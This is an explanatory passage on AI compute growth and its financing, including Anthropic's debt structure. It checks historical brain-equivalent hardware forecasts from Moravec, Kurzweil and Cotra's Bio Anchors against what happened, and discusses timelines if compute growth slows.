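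Continued fourfold yearly growth after that would require total production to grow faster. At the recent 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, quadrupling new capacity each year would require spending to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a seventh of world output.

The leading developers will therefore probably have to slow the growth of their training compute within a few years, even if the supply of computing keeps growing quickly. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now. Growth would continue even if spending levelled off, because companies would still add new and better chips every year.

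### Can AI pay for its own growth?

The companies are betting that AI revenue will eventually cover the cost, and some of that revenue is already arriving. Combined cloud revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon rose 38% from a year earlier to $126 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

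Fast growth also lets a young company borrow against future sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the jump in revenue:

1. A separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors and buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips.
2. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments go towards repaying the debt.
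3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt.
4. Five project companies, each with its own site, have borrowed $15.2 billion in total to build data centres for the chips, with similar support from Google.

Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without its support pays 8.5%. Investors took some direct risk on Anthropic, but they lent far more when a larger company backed the debt. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop leading developers from growing. Anthropic raised about $81 billion more when it went public in November 2026.

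The arrangement works as long as customers keep buying. Broadcom and Google earn money when Anthropic uses more chips, so a fall in demand would reduce their sales just as they had to cover Anthropic's payments. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve count of more than $3 trillion in leases and guarantees that companies in the buildout don't report as debt. Pension funds and insurers hold some of the buildout's debt, so they would share the losses if demand fell.

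More customers don't automatically bring AI companies more profit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that the companies must spend more on computing for every customer they win, and often have to buy it before they know how much they will need. They end up paying for idle chips if they buy too much, or losing customers if they buy too little, as Anthropic risked when its capacity fell short in early 2026.

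How much growth revenue could fund depends on how much human work AI can do. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so an AI industry with a tenth of that in revenue would take in $6 trillion. That could pay for several times the current capital expenditure. But if capital expenditure kept growing by 70% a year, the five companies would be spending $11 trillion a year by 2031, or 18% of what the world's workers earn now, before paying for electricity and staff.

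## Forecasts based on brain-equivalent hardware, checked against what happened

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters have combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with a trend in hardware to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to check these forecasts. Hardware mostly reached the estimated power on time or early, but human-level AI did not arrive at the same time.

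### Dates from the cost of running a brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and strong AI to appear at about the same time. Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year the hardware arrived, but Japan's Earth Simulator had already performed over 3 × 10^13 operations per second in 2002.

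In the 1998 paper, Moravec used the retina to raise the estimate to 100 million MIPS, or roughly 10^14 operations per second. He also changed the machine in his forecast to a $1,000 computer. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s he thought it was doubling every 12 months. At that pace, he expected $1,000 to buy enough computing for a humanlike robot in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to reach that level within a decade, but doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to creating one artificial person when millions of real people were available.

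As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, it was equivalent to a machine of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a person. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent reason to choose that fraction.

Moravec later lengthened the forecast. In a 2009 passage that Grace (2015) quotes, he wrote that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, that a home computer did about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap with the brain would take another 20 or 30 years. That required 13.3 doublings, so his forecast implied a doubling every 18 to 27 months. Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, knew of no evidence for the slowdown. In 2015 she found that hardware gave about a third as much computing per dollar as Moravec's original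 curve implied. At the rate prices were then falling, hardware was only two years behind the curve.

Bostrom's 1998 paper used estimates of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for the human brain. If the largest computers of the day doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

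The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic about cheap machines. According to Yudkowsky's summary, Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that a brain does 2 × 10^16 operations per second and forecast that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. By 2049, $1,000 would buy ten billion times as much computing power, which requires a doubling about every nine months. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lowered his estimate for the brain to 10^16 operations per second and expected human-level machine intelligence by 2029.

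| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Largest supercomputer | About 2010 | By 2002 |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower figure | 10^14 | Largest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper figure | 10^17 | Largest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s | By 2025, at 8 bits |
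| Moravec, 2009 | 10^14 | Home computer | 2029–2039 | By 2025, at 8 bits |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | 2023 | Not yet |

The machines that reached Bostrom's two figures were IBM's Blue Gene/L and Summit.

### What $1,000 buys in 2026

Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in January 2025 for $999. It does about 56 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 450 trillion at 8 bits. Moravec's 1998 forecast of 100 trillion was therefore met at 8 bits and was too high by less than a factor of two at 32 bits. The card needs a computer to run in, and memory has become more expensive since the launch. But $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in today's money, which leaves about $1,000 toward both.

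Moravec's expectations for memory were much further off. He had noticed that computers tended to have about a megabyte of memory for every MIPS, and he thought the same ratio held for brains, which gave the brain 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about a six-thousandth of that. A $1,000 machine can now do the arithmetic Moravec wanted, but with far less fast memory than he thought should go with it.

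Kurzweil's figure is 44 times the card's 8-bit performance. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy that much computing power around 2034, eleven years later than he predicted. He had expected doubling times to keep getting shorter.

Grace compared hourly costs instead. In 2015, she estimated that running Moravec's brain-equivalent would cost about $3 an hour and Kurzweil's 10^16 about $1,000. At the prices given earlier, an H100 costs 75 cents an hour over five years, including electricity. Five H100s now supply 10^16 8-bit operations per second for less than $4 an hour, though part of the improvement since 2015 comes from the lower precision.

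Grace wrote in 2015 that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". There was no revolution, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. She suggested that if we knew we had passed human-level hardware uneventfully, we could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. For anyone who accepts a brain figure of 10^14, there has been evidence against that view for at least a decade.

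Grace also disagreed with Moravec about how much people would spend on the hardware. A $1,000 artificial brain that worked 40 hours a week for three years would cost 16 cents an hour, far less than an employer would have to pay a person. A machine that could replace a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about a million dollars. Someone should therefore build it once the hardware costs a million dollars, which on her price trend happens more than a decade before it costs $1,000. Spending since then supports Grace's view. Developers did not wait for cheap machines, and the largest training runs now cost far more than Moravec's $20 million supercomputer.

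### From running a brain to training one

Moravec expected the factory computers that would do the learning to be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer. If the robot's computer ran at 10^14 operations per second, a factory computer would run at 10^17 and perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. This is about 30 times the roughly 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but less than a hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4 five years later. However, Moravec treated the factory computer as a detail and based his forecast date on the cost of the robot's computer.

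In her 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy focused on training. She estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI says this approach treats compute as a key bottleneck. Nobody knew how much compute the training would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

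- **A human lifetime (5%).** A brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. Machines may need much more if they learn less efficiently than children.
- **Evolution (10%).** This adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Nearly all of it took place in nematode worms, because there were so many of them. The total is about 10^41 FLOP.
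- **The genome (10%).** Here the model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, on the theory that the genome contains evolution's instructions for building a learner.
- **A brain-sized neural network (65%).** The network does about as much computing per second as a brain, and the cost of training it follows from trends in machine learning.

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these were too low. She split the last anchor into three versions according to how much experience the network needs before it can tell whether it did well. The formula is roughly

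training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

If the network uses 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and needs 10^13 examples, training takes 10^29 FLOP when each example requires one second, 3.6 × 10^32 when each requires an hour, and 3 × 10^36 when each requires a year. A person learns almost at once whether a sentence made sense, but may wait years to learn whether founding a company was a good idea. Nobody knew which kind of learning a transformative model would need.

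To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra projected that the price of computing would keep falling and assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She also expected developers to spend more on a single run, with spending rising quickly at first and then more slowly as it became a noticeable share of the economy. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) gives her odds of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

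### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky thinks the method is unsound whichever biological quantity the forecaster picks. His essay is an invented conversation with Moravec, Kurzweil, Open Philanthropy and others, in which each new forecaster corrects the previous one's mistake but repeats what Yudkowsky considers a deeper mistake.

Yudkowsky's main argument is a comparison with energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that brains and AI programs also use computation very differently, so matching the brain's number of operations should not help us predict the date any more than matching its watts. In his view, comparing operations seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains and AI programs use computation.

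He also says that a valid forecast would need three things: a graph of available hardware, a graph of human knowledge about how to build minds, and a function that gives the hardware needed at each level of knowledge. The first exists, but nobody has the other two. The hardware requirement must be falling because knowledge accumulates, and at some point it will fall below the growing amount of hardware available. This shows that AI will come eventually but doesn't give a date.

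For the same reason, Yudkowsky expects biological estimates to be too high more often than too low. Researchers look for methods that need less computation, and if today's methods would take until 2050, they have three decades to find others. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token, or piece of text. He was right that developers would change how they used computation, but he said he didn't expect this design to succeed. It has since become common, and it lets DeepSeek's V4-Pro use only 49 billion parameters per token.

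Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents point out that Cotra's model did include better algorithms. He replied that if the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, as the model assumed, algorithms improved only about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers in 2006 could then have matched any AI of 2021 by using fifty times as much computing as it did, which he found absurd. His opponents could answer that the method was fine but the rate was wrong. If algorithms improved threefold every year, they would improve by a factor of 14 million over 15 years, which is much easier to believe.

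Other defenders said he had misread the purpose of the anchors, which was to set bounds on when transformative AI is likely. The anchors didn't assume developers would train a brain-sized network in the way the model describes. The defenders argued that if a known method would work with a certain amount of compute, a better method could only make AI arrive sooner. This answers part of the objection, but an upper bound on the compute needed gives no reason to put the median estimate near it.

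The comparison with watts also seems too strong. There is direct evidence that AI models improve in a regular way as developers use more training compute, and the brain gives a rough idea of how much might be enough. Energy matters to performance mainly because it powers computation. Yudkowsky's point about dates is more convincing. If the training compute required could lie anywhere from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, the forecast date depends heavily on how much weight each estimate in that range gets, and biology provides little basis for choosing those weights.

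### The parameter that was wrong

In 2022, Cotra shortened her median forecast to 2040. By February 2026, the discussion had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. That month, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the writer Scott Alexander asked how her original report could be right about so much and still be about twenty years too late.

His answer relies on work by two others. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. The table gives the yearly multiples that Alexander reports. The first figure in the middle column was calculated from the other two.

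| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The forecasters came close on spending and on computing per dollar, although they wrote before most of the data-centre boom. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their main error was to underestimate algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%. This error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale.

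Alexander remarked that the model requires growth of about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6 times a year, starting in 2020, that would take about 22 years and end in 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it would take less than 12 years and end in 2031 or 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending growth to slow. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, it gave 2030.

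Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecast. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, which is a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a result nobody has achieved yet, and because progress might require solving several separate problems. Even without that adjustment, the gain is only 68% a year. Alexander cites later research showing that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching an old image network was an easy task with few savings left to find.

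The blogger Nostalgebraist had come close to identifying the problem, arguing that Cotra's model mostly restated Moore's law and adding, almost in passing, that its algorithmic forecast had very little support. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using fixed rates of progress in hardware and algorithms. Treating those rates as uncertain would have given a wider range of dates. Cotra put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers reasonable.

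Alexander concludes that correcting one parameter would have brought Cotra's forecast close to current opinion. That agreement doesn't show the corrected forecast is right, because current opinion is also a forecast. Nobody has yet trained the AI whose arrival Cotra was trying to predict, and 2030 could also be wrong. The input errors are better established, since developers have since built the machines and trained the models.

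David Schneider-Joseph, who co-wrote the work on data-movement limits described earlier, found another problem, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300 times, less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on the energy efficiency of a V100 chip and on comparisons of human technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of algorithms in 2020, so they would have given nearly the same figure in 2000 or 2040.

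This matters because, in the model, algorithms then improve from 2020 onwards. If Cotra had made the same estimate in 2000, she would have started the improvement twenty years earlier. With a halving every two and a half years, the requirement for 2020 would have been 256 times lower. The starting point therefore depended partly on when she wrote the report. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this problem, which suggests that correcting the growth rate alone doesn't fully repair the model.

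### How much came from algorithms

According to Epoch AI, better algorithms accounted for 46% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and physical computing accounted for the other 54%. In Alexander's own figures, algorithms account for nearly half of the improvement since 2020, although he writes that it "really has come from compute".

The two percentages don't fully separate the effects of better methods and larger machines, because most of the gains from better methods depend on the size of the model, as the first section described. Much of the spending on larger machines would also have been wasted without those methods.

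Effective compute also roughly indicates where AI stands on Cotra's scale. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, that was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is close to the one-second example above, but still almost six orders of magnitude below a requirement of 10^35 FLOP.

Yet models already do much more than one-second tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that the best models had time horizons of hours and were about to reach a day. He takes this as evidence against the shortest of Cotra's anchors, but her horizon was the amount of experience behind each training example, not the length of a finished task. A model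 can learn from short examples and then do a long job in many small steps. If that continues to work, her longer-horizon versions greatly overestimated the training needed.

Alexander sees only one sharp change since Cotra wrote, when developers in 2024 trained models to use more computation to reason before they answer. He thinks it was too small to explain the forecast's error. Critics reply that it is the kind of new way to use computation that Yudkowsky expected. Both can be right, since a change can greatly affect what models do without adding many orders of magnitude to the computation needed to train them.

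### What AI can do in late 2026

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The weekly newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had taken 88 hours to solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics.

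That same November, Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and overlook the most important findings.

A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably learn to write a good research report, so this combination looks strange by human standards. Part of the explanation may be that a model can keep attempting a proof, with Lean checking each attempt exactly, while no such checker exists for a report on data centres. Epoch AI's staff also know their own work unusually well, so their standard is demanding.

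AI has passed people in some kinds of work years before reaching them in others. Forecasts based on hardware parity don't allow for this unevenness, because they give a single date for when a machine becomes as able as a person. A forecaster could say the same model arrived earlier or later than forecast, depending on the task.

Supercomputers reached Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power by 2002, but a $1,000 computer may not reach Kurzweil's until 2034. The recent breakthroughs fall between those dates, which gives some support to the idea that they required roughly brain-like amounts of computing, but a range of more than thirty years could include them by coincidence. So far, reaching a particular brain estimate has been a poor predictor of imminent advances. Improvements have followed the amount of training compute, combined with progress in algorithms, much more closely.

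### If growth in computing slows

The older forecasts assumed that hardware would keep improving at least until it matched the brain. More recent ones have to account for what happens if funding or chip factories can no longer keep up with the growth in computing, perhaps around 2030.

An invented example shows why the chance of a large advance in any one year would fall. Suppose the advance requires between one and a million times today's effective compute, and each of those six orders of magnitude is equally likely to contain the threshold. The chance of crossing it in a given year depends on how much of those orders of magnitude developers cover that year. The table assumes that growth in physical compute becomes 3.5 times slower, the middle of the range in *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post discussed earlier.

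| Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Chance of crossing the threshold in a year |
|---|---|---|
| As in Epoch AI's data | 1.03 | 17% |
| Physical compute slows, algorithms don't | 0.64 | 11% |
| Both slow by the same proportion | 0.29 | 5% |

If nobody crosses the threshold before growth slows, the wait could be long. In the last row, covering half the range takes ten years instead of three. The last two rows differ in whether algorithms can keep improving without fast-growing computing power.

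*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that they can't. It uses the relation

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

For instance, suppose time horizons double every six months while compute grows fourfold a year. If compute then only doubles each year, its growth rate has halved, and time horizons double every twelve months. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month requires about 4.4 doublings, which would take 4.4 years instead of 2.2.

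The paper fits the relation to OpenAI, which has the most data on both quantities, and uses the company's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. After that, it assumes compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. The delays are longest for long tasks and for high reliability. Models reach a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so more of the progress toward 80% happens after compute growth slows. This is a plausible reason to expect milestones later than a straight extrapolation predicts, but the formula doesn't allow better algorithms to make up for slower hardware growth.

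Some evidence from 2026 suggests that they might. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an article from November, cites METR's study of progress inside Anthropic. METR was confident that an acceleration in late 2025 had not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check the study because it relies on Anthropic's internal measure of ability and on data that isn't public.

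The article also presents opposing arguments from the technologist Ramez Naam, who says that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each further advance will need exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. If they are right, a shortage of computing power would slow research even when AI does most of the work.

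Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the work on silicon and data-movement limits cited in an earlier section, discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes AI research far more productive on a fixed pool of computers. That research produces better AI, which does still better research, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it runs out. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

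Several other forecasters expect faster progress than Erdil. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Paul Christiano, one of the advisers Carlsmith consulted, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. On timelines this short, a slowdown in computing around 2030 would come too late to matter much.

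If the software loop works, AI would surpass people using existing chips, so the supply of chips in 2030 is a poor guide to when that will happen. If the loop stalls, progress will again depend on how fast computing grows. Nobody has seen a fully automated research process run, so the estimates rest largely on judgement about whether diminishing returns will overtake the gains.

Some of the disagreement can be checked soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
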